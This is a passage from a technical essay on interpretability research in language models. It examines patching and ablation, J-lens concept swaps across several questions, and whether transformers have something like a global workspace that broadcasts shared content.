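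Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows why patching and ablation can disagree. In a simplified model, several components add to one decision score. Let αᵢ be the strength of component i and βᵢ its weight in the score. The two interventions change the score by different amounts:

patching: βᵢ(αᵢ(donor) − αᵢ(recipient))

ablation: −βᵢαᵢ(recipient)

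Suppose the score is −1 and the decision flips above 0. Each component has a weight of 1 and a strength of −0.5 in this run and 1 in the donor run. Patching any one component raises the score to 0.5 and flips the decision, but removing one raises it only to −0.5, so the decision stays the same. Khemais concludes that when components are redundant, ablation understates a component's importance and patching overstates it. In a test of joint flips, a patched copy may therefore be able to drive every readout even if it is not the only copy that normally does so.

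Pretrained transformers show a similar pattern. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensation is there before the ablation. On this account, some components constantly push against a signal from earlier in the network. Removing the signal also removes the opposition to it, which looks like a repair.

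Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements as true or false. They set the signal in one or two important neurons to different strengths λ, where 1 is its normal value, −1 its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 the midpoint. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

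Of the 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. On this scale, swapping in a matched donor's value always gives λ = −1. Setting a neuron to zero gives a different λ for each prompt, so the same ablation can be strong on one prompt and weak on another. This is a good reason to base a joint test on donor swaps and use ablation as a supplement.

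### What carries over to transformers

He and Wu also tried the transplant in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained transformer. The model first answered a question about ownership with a person's name. It then received a list of names and locker codes, and had to give the code for the person it had just named. He and Wu replaced the layer 4 residual stream at the generated name with a donor's. As before, the hybrid answer combined the donor's owner with the recipient's list.

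The transplant raised hybrid answers from 12 to 71 of 128, but copies of the donor's code only from 5 to 11. In 71 of the 72 cases where the answer changed, restoring the original attention pattern at the answer position in layers 20 to 27 brought back the original answer. Installing the new pattern alone reproduced the transplant's effect, also in 71 cases. The content therefore worked in much the same way as in AFGW, by changing where in the list the model attended.

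This experiment is much weaker evidence for a workspace, because patching at a printed name so early is close to editing the text. It also measured only one readout, and He and Wu did not run the three-receiver test in Qwen.

Other experiments found hybrid answers in transformers without editing a printed word. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) studied 18 models on tasks that ask for one item from a context. For example, they took the residual stream at the final position of a prompt asking for the city and patched it into a second prompt, which asked a different question about a story set in Paris. The patched model gave the hybrid answer "Paris", applying the first prompt's question to the second prompt's story. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, patching at the best layer gave the hybrid answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives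 to the correct answer.

The patched layer determines which pattern appears. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor got hybrid answers from patches at layers 15 and 16, while patches after layer 27 gave the donor's own answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, saw the same change in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks. In one example, the original answer was "coffee" and the donor's was "tea". Patching the last token between layers 34 and 52 gave "beer", and patching it after layer 56 gave "tea". At the earlier layers, the vector still pointed to a place in the story, and at the later ones it already contained the drink. A joint test in a transformer should therefore patch before the lookup, because a later patch would measure how the model relays an answer it has already retrieved.

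Transformers also lack AFGW's fixed receivers. Variengien and Winsor found attention heads in Pythia-2.8b that helped to retrieve a city only if it had a particular name, such as Cusco. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how nine models work out which items in a list belong together, as in "Ann loves pie". They built donors for which three signals predicted different answers: the group's position in the list, the item named in the question, and a direct pointer to the answer. The models used all three. When the group was in the middle of a list of 20 groups with three items each, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model. A patch that replaced only one of these signals could fail on every readout even if they all used the same mixture.

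Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, ran a hybrid test on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Each prompt contained a passage and a table that gave a letter to each of four languages, and the model had to give the letter for the passage's language. The hybrid answer was the letter that the recipient prompt's table gave to the language of the donor prompt's passage. Patching the residual stream around layer 40, at the end of the prompt, produced this letter 23 to 40 percentage points more often than a typical other wrong letter.

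Mazaheri also compared a J-lens reading with the answers. Three components at layer 39 moved the reading towards the donor's language by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer scores differed by a factor of 7.4. Patching the whole residual stream led the model to choose the hybrid letter in 29 of 80 prompt pairs, while patching only the attention output did so in one. These results support keeping probe readings out of the joint flip rate.

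Another result raises doubts about whether a transformer has anything like AFGW's single message. Qwen's attention at layer 39 brought 16.5 times as much information about the language to the end of the prompt when the question required it as when it didn't. AFGW computes its message once and sends it to every receiver, but Qwen may collect this information separately for each question. Mazaheri found no part of the passage where a patch transferred the language, so it is unclear whether Qwen uses one shared copy to answer such questions.

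All these transformer experiments measured one answer per patched state, but He and Wu's locker task could be extended to measure three. After the model names the owner, separate continuations of the same patched conversation could each supply a different list (locker codes, colours or access rights) and ask a question about it. The donor's lists would have to differ from the recipient's, so that relaying and recombining give different answers to all three questions. If the model often gave the recombined answer to all three, that would show that one internal state can serve three lookups in a pretrained transformer, although the state's content would still be a name that the model had already written down.

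## Swapping one country for another across different questions

He and Wu could send one packet to three receivers because they had built the routes themselves. The closest experiment in a large pretrained transformer is by Gurnee and colleagues, who replaced France with China inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. If these answers all depend on the same internal representation of France, one swap should change every answer.

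### A direction for each country

To swap two countries, an experimenter first needs a direction for each. The J-lens finds these by working backwards from the output. The unembedding matrix has one row for every token, so let u be the row for "France". If the final-layer vector changes by Δ, the score for "France" changes by u·Δ, leaving aside a normalisation step. A small change δ at layer l shifts the final layer by about Jₗδ, where Jₗ is the averaged Jacobian. The score therefore changes by

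u · (Jₗδ) = (Jₗᵀu) · δ

The vector v = Jₗᵀu is the J-lens direction for "France" at layer l. A change along v raises the score more than any other change of the same size.

A Jacobian from a single prompt partly reflects what the model is doing in that prompt. In a sentence about capitals, for example, a push towards France may mainly raise the score for "Paris". Averaging over many prompts largely cancels these prompt-specific effects and leaves the model's general tendency to say "France".

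The average still mixes two kinds of effect. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the J-lens, finds that the Jacobians are largest where the earlier and later positions coincide, and at a few specific positions that stand out across the whole text. The first kind of effect concerns the next word, and an output circuit could produce it without a shared store. The second kind is more relevant to broadcast. According to Nanda, versions of the lens that use only the current position do just slightly better than the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle layer. Much of the J-lens's advantage thus seems to come from effects on later words. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* proposes a lens that leaves out the coinciding positions, and this lens would be a good tool for repeating the country test.

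The J-space contains only sparse combinations of J-lens directions because, with no limit on how many were combined, they could reproduce almost any activation. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues also allow no negative weights. An algorithm called gradient pursuit looks for the best combination under these constraints, and whatever remains of the activation counts as outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the country swap, which uses only two directions.

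### What the swap does to an activation

The swap h + V(σ(c) − c) requires c, the strengths of the two directions in the activation. A dot product with each direction would give misleading values because the directions for two countries usually overlap. Suppose both directions have length 1, their dot product is 0.6, and the activation contains 3 units of France and 0.5 of China. Its dot product with the China direction is 0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.3, most of which comes from France. Gurnee and colleagues instead use the pseudoinverse of V, which corrects for the overlap and recovers 3 and 0.5. The swap then leaves 0.5 units of France and 3 of China.

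With only two directions, the edit simplifies to

V(σ(c) − c) = (c_France − c_China)(v_China − v_France)

How much the swap changes the activation depends on how much more strongly the activation represented France than China. If the two strengths are nearly equal, the swap does almost nothing, however important the country is to the answer.

At double strength, the experimenter adds this edit twice, which in the example gives −2 units of France and 5.5 of China. This is no longer a swap, and the network may never produce such a combination on its own, which is another reason to give less weight to flips at double strength.

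### The same swap under sixteen questions

The prompts about France included "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". After the swap, the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four items and four questions. Four items give twelve ordered pairs (France to China and China to France count separately), so each question had twelve trials, making 192 trials across the sixteen questions. A trial counted as a success only if the answer for the new item became the model's most likely output.

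The swap succeeded on 76 of the 192 trials (40%) at normal strength and on 101 (53%) at double strength. The success rate varied widely by category. At normal strength, the swap succeeded on 42 of the 48 country trials and none of the 48 number-word trials. It sometimes succeeded with months and rarely with animals, for a total of 34 successes in those 96 trials.

When a swap failed, the model's top answer was usually still the correct one for the original item, and the new item's answer often appeared further down the list. The intervention seems to have pushed the model in the right direction, but too weakly. General damage to the computation would have produced more answers that fit neither item.

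Swaps tended to fail for concepts that were weakly present in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues measured presence as the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens direction in an unmodified run, averaged over the positions of the word itself and the answer. Countries scored highest and number words lowest. Some of this relationship follows from the swap formula, because a weakly present source usually means a small difference between the two concepts' strengths, and therefore a small edit. The correlation is a reason to doubt that the failures are evidence against shared content, but we can infer little from it about what the network does with numbers.

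Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the number words. The model may calculate with small integers outside the workspace, or it may represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens directions for "two" or "three". Nanda gives a general reason to take the first explanation seriously. A direction that many circuits write to and read from works like a shared interface in a computer program, so training should favour keeping it consistent. If only one circuit reads what another produces, as could be the case for simple number facts, the two can use a private direction.

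Gurnee and colleagues' "template lens", another way of finding directions, could distinguish between the two explanations. It derives a word's direction from the model's activations at the end of passages that lead up to that word. On questions with a hidden intermediate step, swaps along these directions worked about as well as J-lens swaps when the concept was a single token, and better when it took several. If template swaps changed the answers about numbers, the problem would be the J-lens directions. If they also failed, separate circuits for numbers would be more likely.

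### How many swaps changed all four answers

The 192 trials form 48 groups, each with four questions about the same pair of items. A coordinated flip requires all four trials in a group to succeed. Gurnee and colleagues show the individual outcomes at normal strength in a separate grid for each question, so the grid totals only set limits on the number of coordinated flips.

The joint count can't be determined from the total at double strength and could be anywhere from 0 to 25. The 101 successes could fill at most 25 groups of four, with one left over. They could also leave every group incomplete, since 48 groups with up to three successes each can hold 144. If every trial succeeded independently at the average rate, the expected number of complete groups would be 48 × (101/192)⁴, or about 4.

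At normal strength, the results by category narrow the number of country groups that flipped completely to between six and ten out of twelve. The country trials had six failures, and a group can contain at most four, so the failures fell in at least two groups and at most six.

| Category | Successful trials, normal strength | Groups in which all four answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 | 6 to 10 of 12 |
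| Months and animals | 34 of 96 | 0 to 8 of 24 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 76 of 192 | 6 to 18 of 48 |

So at least half of the country swaps changed all four answers. This is the experiment's best evidence for coordinated flips, and the overall rate of 40% greatly understates its strength.

The number of complete groups is also well above the roughly one expected if swaps succeeded independently at the overall average rate. That excess comes from pooling categories in which the swap nearly always works with one in which it never does. For countries alone, independent trials would give 12 × (42/48)⁴, or about 7 complete groups, which is within the possible range. The high joint rate is still informative, but the country results therefore don't show that failures on different questions tend to occur together.

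Twelve pairs from four countries are still a small sample, and a poorly fitting direction for one country would affect six pairs. All sixteen questions depend on the swapped word, so the experiment has no control question whose answer should stay the same, such as one about a different country. The earlier concern about separate copies of the country also applies, because the swap covers the question.

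### Other directions that carry the same concept

Results from the test in which the model names an item from a category suggest that not every direction associated with France would have worked equally well. Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without the J-lens. They recorded the residual stream just before the model's response to a request to talk about the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then used gradient pursuit to split each vector into a J-space part, which combines 16 J-lens directions, and a remainder. Swaps along the J-space part succeeded on 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for swaps along the remainder.

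They got a similar result when they told the model that it might contain an implanted thought and asked it to report what it detected. Adding the J-space part of a concept to the user's message made the model report that concept almost as often as adding the J-lens direction did. Adding the rest of the concept rarely produced a report, even at several times the strength.

In both experiments, however, Gurnee and colleagues scaled the two parts to the same length. The J-space part holds 6% to 7% of the variance, so it is naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. Equal scaling therefore makes it roughly four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as in the original vector. The comparison shows that the J-space part has far more effect for its length, but the 59% and 5% do not measure how much each part contributes in a normal run. The experiment that held the J-lens coordinates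 fixed is better evidence on that point, because the remainder then lost even its small effect on the choice of item.

This control also concerns naming, the readout that best suits the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues found a smaller gap between the two parts on questions with a hidden intermediate step, but they did not report the comparison for the sixteen questions. The rest of the France vector may matter more for finding a capital than for saying "France".

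### Selected for their effect on the output

Butlin and colleagues raise a related objection to the whole approach. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on later tokens, so we should expect these directions to have wide effects inside the network. Each direction could produce its effects through a different route.

Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence in the network's weights that J-lens directions are unusual. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies them about ten times as much as random directions, but it amplifies the directions that individual neurons write to hardly more than random ones. Some attention heads also copy J-lens directions to other positions unusually strongly and accurately. To check that this wasn't due to how the directions are arranged, they randomly rotated the whole set, which preserves all the lengths and angles within it. No head copied the rotated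 set nearly as well.

The rotation doesn't resolve the objection, because it also destroys the directions' effect on the output, which may explain the result. A better comparison would use directions that have an equally large effect on later tokens but were found by another method. Gurnee and colleagues looked at features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large set of recurring directions. The features that the J-lens read most sharply were amplified the most. But because the J-lens was used to rank the features, this comparison has the same problem.

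The comparison between the J-lens and the tuned lens is more helpful. The tuned lens, an older method, trains a map from each layer to the model's final prediction, and it predicts the next token better than the J-lens at every depth. But swaps along its directions changed the answers to questions with a hidden step considerably less often, so a direction can predict the output well without being useful for a swap. A critic can still say that the J-lens selects for influence, because it measures causal effects.

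The method chose the China direction because it raises the score for "China". This explains some readouts much better than others, since it doesn't guarantee that the model will answer "Beijing" to one question and "Asia" to another. Butlin and colleagues say that the range of effects was not predictable and that the finding is far from trivial.

Nanda considers a simpler explanation specific to countries. The model might have a general direction for "Frenchness". Adding "is a capital city" to it would give Paris, and adding "is a country" would give France. The model would then work out "French" and "capital" in parallel and add them, rather than first identifying the country and then looking up its capital. Swapping Frenchness for Chineseness would change all four answers, since each is a sum that includes the Frenchness direction.

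Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because swapping the intermediate concept works at earlier layers than swapping the answer. But that evidence comes from the questions with a hidden step, and Gurnee and colleagues do not report the same comparison for the sixteen questions. Such sums are also most plausible for countries, the category with by far the best results. One test would be to remove everything the China direction shares with the directions for "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", then repeat the swap. If the answers still changed, the model would have to be getting them from the country.

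### A shared set or a unified stream

Even if the directions are special, they may form only a set of accessible representations and not a unified stream. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for such a set. They also see signs of a unified stream but aren't fully convinced.

A coordinated flip for France supports a loose set, in which each kind of content has its own connections, more than a single stream. It shows that one direction can affect four different answers, but not that months reach their questions through the same mechanisms as countries, or that a month and a country compete for the same space. A loose set would explain the gap between 42 successes for countries and none for number words, but so would a single stream that the J-lens captured only in part.

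Butlin and colleagues call this hypothetical stream the W-space. It might have one representation for "dog" even if the vocabulary has several tokens for it, and separate ones for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. It might also have one for "sheepdog", which may not be a single token. The J-space would then leave out some of these contents and include others several times, so a failed swap would be weak evidence about the W-space.

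Competition between contents would be a sign of a stream. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on two things at once. When the two things were citrus fruits and farm animals, they hardly affected each other. At tokens where one concept was among the top ten J-lens readings, the other was too 46% of the time, close to the 53% in a control that compared separate prompts. When the model instead had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the two shared a token only 9% of the time, against 29% in the control. A calculation and an unrelated concept therefore seem to compete, which is hard to explain if each has a completely separate route into the J-space. The effect on the calculation was modest, as its result still reached the top five readings somewhere in the response on 72% of trials, down from 95% when it was the only task.

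On the output side, the attention heads that copy J-lens directions could be a shared mechanism. Butlin and colleagues point out that these heads' scores are averages over many directions. A head could score well even if it carried only some of them, such as those for countries but not those for numbers. To support a unified stream, the same heads would have to carry most of the contents accurately.

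### Replications in other models

Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to reproduce the main findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They computed the J-lens from only 25 sequences of 128 tokens, and Nanda considers the core claims replicated. The individual results were more mixed:

| Experiment in Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Naming an item after a swap | Weak but positive effect |
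| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Facts that require an intermediate step | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planning a rhyme; multi-step arithmetic | Not replicated |

Nanda suggests that the last two failures could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model. The result for facts is the most relevant to the country test. Nanda thinks the facts Qwen could handle were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, which may be related by simple addition. If so, what looks like several lookups from one country could be a sum of the kind described above, at least in Qwen.

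The list doesn't include the sixteen-question test, so this replication doesn't show whether one country swap changes four answers in Qwen. It still supports the J-lens as a method and the idea that models keep intermediate results in a readable form.

At normal strength, the swap worked for 88% of the country trials and none of the number trials, even though Claude generates countries and numbers in the same way. The explanation for the country results therefore has to be more specific than next-token prediction. This weakens the broader objection that any autoregressive model, meaning one that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, would show the same results because it has to carry information about words it may say later. The objection is fair when applied to the directions alone, since the J-lens will return one for each of those words in any transformer by construction.

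Results from older models also count against the objection, but only weakly so far. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a failed attempt to reproduce the J-lens in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. The attempt was meant to test whether the lens corrects for differences in coordinates between early and late layers. This concerns reading activations, so it doesn't show what a country swap would do.

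Running the country test on more models should be fairly easy. Nanda reports that computing a lens from four prompts for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, already provides J-lenses for eight models. The most informative cases would be models that know the capitals, languages and continents but whose answers do not change to match the swapped-in country.

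## Swapping the language of a passage: some readouts change and others do not

The country test measured only the model's answers to factual questions about the country. A language model also uses information without being asked about it. For example, it continues a Spanish passage in Spanish, so some part of the network must be using the passage's language. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a single swap would change both kinds of use. The swap changed the model's answers to questions about the language, but the model kept writing in the original language.

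### Four answers that change and two that do not

The experiment used eight short passages. The language of each was obvious from the text, but the text never named it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received each passage with several different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the J-lens coordinates of the true language and another language at the tokens of the question, and left the tokens of the passage alone. For a Spanish passage with French swapped in, the results were:

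| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage change language partway? | Yes | Yes |

In the other passages too, the first four kinds of answer followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the last two hardly changed. Eight passages are too few to estimate a rate precisely, since even eight flips out of eight are compatible with a true rate of 69% (the one-sided 95% lower limit, 0.05^(1/8)). But the gap between the two groups is far too large to be chance. Because the first four flipped so often, they must also have often flipped together on the same trial.

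These four answers seem to come from different lookups. García Márquez was Colombian and the peseta was Spain's currency, so the model apparently used the language to choose the author and the country to choose the currency. This favours the idea that the model uses shared content in several ways, but the general Frenchness direction that Nanda considers could also explain these answers.

In the J-lens readings, "Spanish" appeared among the top three tokens at comparable rates in all the tasks, including those that the swap left unchanged. Someone who looked only at these readings would have concluded that the model used the language in the same way in every task.

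The model's unchanged "Yes" when asked whether the passage changes language is weaker evidence than it looks. Gurnee and colleagues had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage, and they find the "Yes" notable because the swap should have made the surrounding Spanish count as French too. But a coordinate swap exchanges the two values, so a token with 3 units of Spanish and 1 of French has 1 of Spanish and 3 of French afterwards. The inserted sentence would then count as Spanish, so the passage would still contain two languages and "Yes" would be correct with or without the swap. A sharper test would apply the swap only to the second half of a passage entirely in Spanish. If the model used J-lens directions to detect a change of language, it would report one even though the text has none.

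The continuation doesn't have this flaw. If the model relied on the swapped direction to choose its next word, it should have started writing French. The first word is the most informative, because each Spanish word the model writes is further evidence that the text is in Spanish.

### The length of a line

A model that continues a text with lines of fixed width has to break them at roughly the right column, so it must keep track of how many characters the current line holds. Gurnee and colleagues used eleven such passages with three tasks. This time the swap covered every position, and it mapped each number in the forties to the corresponding number in the sixties. For one passage, the results were:

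| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | none | break near the right column | same break |
| State the line length | at 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | at more than 20 positions | F | S |

Across the eleven passages, the two kinds of answer reliably followed the swap and the line break did not.

The number 46 should have become 66, but the model reported a slightly different number, probably because it holds several neighbouring estimates at once. In another test with a line of 40 characters, "39", "41" and "43" appeared in the J-lens beside "forty". If so, a swap would move the whole cluster, and the model could report a neighbour of the intended number. The first letter can't reveal such an error, because every number in the sixties begins with S.

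The unchanged line break needs a different interpretation from the unchanged Spanish. "Spanish" was active while the model worked on the continuation, so the swap had something to replace. No number showed up in the readings during the line-break task, so this edit probably changed very little, and it can't show whether the line-break circuit would respond to a strong number direction. The better evidence that line breaking doesn't depend on the J-space is that the model put the break in the right place while the J-lens showed no number. An experimenter could test whether the circuit would respond by adding the direction for "sixty" during the line-break task, at the strength that number directions reach when the model has to report the length.

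The readouts stayed the same for different reasons in the two experiments. The language was in the J-space but the continuation didn't follow it, whereas the count wasn't in the J-space until a question required it. Gurnee and colleagues compare the line break to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual system can guess where an object is while reporting that they see nothing.

### A concept that surfaces only on request

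Content can also be present in the J-space for some time before it affects the output. Gurnee and colleagues began their test of implanted thoughts with a run in which they implanted nothing. They started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, and the most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens had already shown "elephant" in the user's message, at the comma after "If so". This suggested that the model was reporting whatever its J-space had held while it read the message.

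They then added a single J-lens direction, such as the one for "lightning", at every token of the message. In a test with 100 concepts, the model named the added concept on most trials. It did so where the reply had to state what it had detected, and "lightning" did not appear earlier.

This counts against the simplest account of J-lens directions, on which adding one makes the model say the word at the next opportunity. It is less informative about broadcast, because naming was the only readout. The earlier points in the reply are also easy controls, because in the middle of a stock phrase one next word is usually so likely that a moderate push towards "lightning" would rarely change the output. A harder test would ask the model for something that follows from the implanted thought, such as the sound that comes after it, without asking it to name the thought. If the model answered "thunder",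 the content would be available for reasoning as well as for report.

### Whether the theory predicts the split

Dehaene and Naccache think the language result agrees with the theory, because the swap affected high-level tasks and left routine ones unchanged. Their 2001 account already allowed for routine tasks to be unaffected. The split also resembles their size illusions. Continuing to write in Spanish corresponds to the accurate grip, and answering "French" corresponds to the mistaken judgement of size.

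The results are inconsistent with a stricter version of global broadcast, in which every computation that needs the passage's language takes it from the shared content. The swap changed the shared content at the question, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish, a task that needs the language. Across all the tasks, the effect was local, though broad enough to cover four different answers.

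Butlin and colleagues explain why the theory doesn't require the strict version. In the theory's traditional form, some computations don't respond to the workspace directly, but each takes place inside a module that receives the workspace's contents. If one module both predicts Spanish words and answers questions about Spanish, the swapped content reached that module, but part of the module's work didn't use it. However, a transformer may consist of many circuits of different sizes rather than such modules, and then it is unclear how many circuits a content has to reach before the broadcast counts as global.

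### Sorting the tasks before the swap

The weaker prediction, that flexible tasks follow the swap and automatic ones need not, can easily become circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as an operational definition of automatic processing in a language model. Under that definition, any task that fails to follow the swap is automatic, so no result could count against broadcast.

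The danger is smaller for the experiments above, because Gurnee and colleagues chose tasks where the distinction seemed clear, and continuing a text is what language models are mostly trained to do. But they acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will engage the J-space. Nanda also warns that such results are easy to overinterpret after the fact.

Factual recall shows that the labels "automatic" and "flexible" can be unstable. Gurnee and colleagues list recalling a single fact among the tasks that don't need the J-space. Yet completing "the capital of France is" requires recalling a single fact, and their country swap changed most answers of this kind. Both findings could be right. He and Wu's models with a second route could work without the workspace but still responded to a wrong message in it. Similarly, a model might find the capital by another route when the J-space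 content is missing, but use the wrong country if the J-space contains it. Recall would then look automatic when tested by ablation, even though a swap would make it look flexible.

Experimenters therefore need labels that don't depend on either intervention. One source is research on people, and Dehaene and Naccache propose several tests that separate conscious from unconscious processing in humans:

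- In the local-global test, people hear short sequences of sounds. The brain can predict the next sound from the one before it even in sleep or coma, but using the pattern of the whole sequence requires consciousness.
- In trace conditioning, people learn that one signal predicts another. They can learn this without awareness if the signals overlap, but not if a gap of a second or two separates them. A version for Claude uses word lists in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of other words in between.
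- In the inclusion/exclusion test, people either give the response that a cue suggests or deliberately avoid it. Avoiding it requires conscious control.

An experimenter could build language tasks on these patterns and label them using the human results. For example, "name a language that this passage is not written in" would count as flexible because it requires avoiding the obvious answer. Human labels won't always apply to the model. Few people could break lines at the right column without looking or counting, but the model does it routinely.

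Labelling tasks by how well practised they are fits the model better. To test whether practice matters, one could train a model to answer "blue" after Spanish passages and "green" after French ones, and repeat the language swap at intervals during training. If well-practised tasks move to dedicated circuits, the swap should change the colour early on and gradually lose its effect. If the swap worked equally well after long practice, practice would not explain why the Spanish continuation stayed the same.

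Interference is another possible measure of whether a task is automatic. The earlier test with citrus fruits and arithmetic suggests that a calculation competes with other contents for the J-space. The experimenter could have the model do a sum without writing it out during each task, and label the task automatic if the model's accuracy on it doesn't fall. This uses only the model's answers, so it needs neither a swap nor a J-lens reading.

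Wherever the labels come from, the experimenter should fix them, along with the answer each task should give after a swap, before running any swaps. A flexible task that keeps the old answer would count against broadcast if the same patch changes which language the model names for the same passage. An automatic task that follows the swap would not count against broadcast, since broadcast makes content available to any process, but it would count against the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space.

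### Another copy of the language

Even with good labels, an unchanged answer is ambiguous. The model needs some information about a passage's language to continue it in Spanish, so the continuation must have used something that the swap left intact. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article about the J-lens, suggests that the model has at least two components or routes for the same fact. On this account, one serves automatic language processing, the other serves report and flexible reasoning, and the swap disrupts only the second.

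This is consistent with the theory, because specialised processors can keep information of their own. But the unchanged continuation would then not be evidence that a routine process received the new content and ignored it, because the process may have been reading the old content from somewhere else.

The passage itself is an obvious place for the model to find the language. The swap covered only the question, so the passage's tokens still carried Spanish in their J-lens directions and in everything else the network had stored about them. When the model starts to write, it can attend directly to those tokens. The line-length swap covered every position, so it left no untouched J-lens copy in the passage. The model still broke the line correctly, so it must have stored the count in some other form in that task.

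Another test by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that the model can also hold a second form of a language, at least for programming languages. They showed it JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python, which raised "python" in the J-lens. They also trained a probe to detect real Python and removed the probe's J-space part. They repeated the test with verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, using 24 examples for each property. In all four cases, the instruction moved the remaining probe's output by no more than about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property moved it by three to six. The model therefore kept a record of what the text was, separate from the label it had been told to imagine, though a probe can't show that the model uses this record to continue the text.

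A patch could. The experimenter would take many passages in Spanish and their French translations, and compute the average difference between their activations at each layer:

d = mean(h | French) − mean(h | Spanish) = d_J + d_rest

d_J is the part that J-lens directions account for, and d_rest is everything else. Gurnee and colleagues have used average differences of this kind to replace intermediate results in arithmetic, so the method can work without the J-lens. For the language test, the experimenter would add d_rest at the tokens of the passage, the question and the reply, while holding the J-lens coordinates for both languages at their original values in all later layers. Otherwise, later layers could detect the new French content and write "French" back into the J-space.

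Three patches would show where the continuation gets its language. The table gives the language in which the model should continue a Spanish passage.

| Source of the continuation's language | J-lens swap at all tokens | d_rest at all tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions in the passage | French | Spanish | French |
| The rest of the activations | Spanish | French | French |
| Either source is enough to keep it Spanish | Spanish | Spanish | French |

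The last column is also a control. If the model still wrote Spanish after both patches, the patches would have missed some of the information, and the other columns would be hard to interpret. This could easily happen, because the layers below the patch still process Spanish words, and Mazaheri's attempts to transfer a passage's language in Qwen failed. Starting the patch lower in the network would help, but near the bottom it would amount to rewriting the passage in French.

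The experimenter should also ask the model to name the language under each patch. If the d_rest patch made the continuation French but the model's answer was still "Spanish", naming the language and writing in it would use separate copies of the language information. If the patch changed both, even with the J-lens coordinates fixed, the content outside the J-space would affect more readouts than the J-lens direction does, making it the better candidate for a global workspace.

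## Blending two concepts: do readouts switch at the same point?

Blending two contents is more informative than fully swapping one for the other. A full swap acts as strongly as possible on every computation that reads a content, so several separate circuits, each with its own competition between Spanish and French, could all change their answers together even if they share nothing. In a blend, the experimenter mixes the two contents in proportions from 0 to 1 and records the proportion at which each readout switches. If one winner drives all the readouts, they should switch at the same proportion on any given trial, whereas separate local competitions should each have their own threshold.

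### One threshold or three

Suppose an experimenter blends France and China in three sentences and, after each one, asks about the capital, the language and the continent. Let α be China's share of the blend. The table gives invented values of α at which the three answers, in that order, change from France's to China's.

| Sentence | One winner | Separate competitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.50 |
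| B | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.60 |
| C | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 |

A full swap (α = 1) changes all nine answers in both columns, and every question has an average threshold of 0.50 in both, so neither result distinguishes the two kinds of network. The difference only appears when comparing the three answers for the same sentence. At α = 0.45, a network with one winner gives three Chinese answers for sentence A and three French answers for each of the other sentences. A network with separate competitions gives a mix of Chinese and French answers for every sentence, such as Beijing, French and Europe for sentence A.

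There is also an intermediate case, in which all the questions read one shared signal that changes gradually. Let s(α) be a signal that rises from 0 for France to 1 for China, and let question i switch when s exceeds θᵢ. The thresholds of two questions then differ by about

αᵢ − αⱼ ≈ (θᵢ − θⱼ) / s′

where s′ is the slope of the signal around the switch. If θ is 0.4 for one question and 0.6 for another, a slope of 1 puts their thresholds 0.2 apart, and a slope of 20 only 0.01 apart. A sharp switch in a shared signal therefore makes its readers agree even if some are more sensitive than others. With a gradual signal, the thresholds differ, but they rise and fall together from sentence to sentence.

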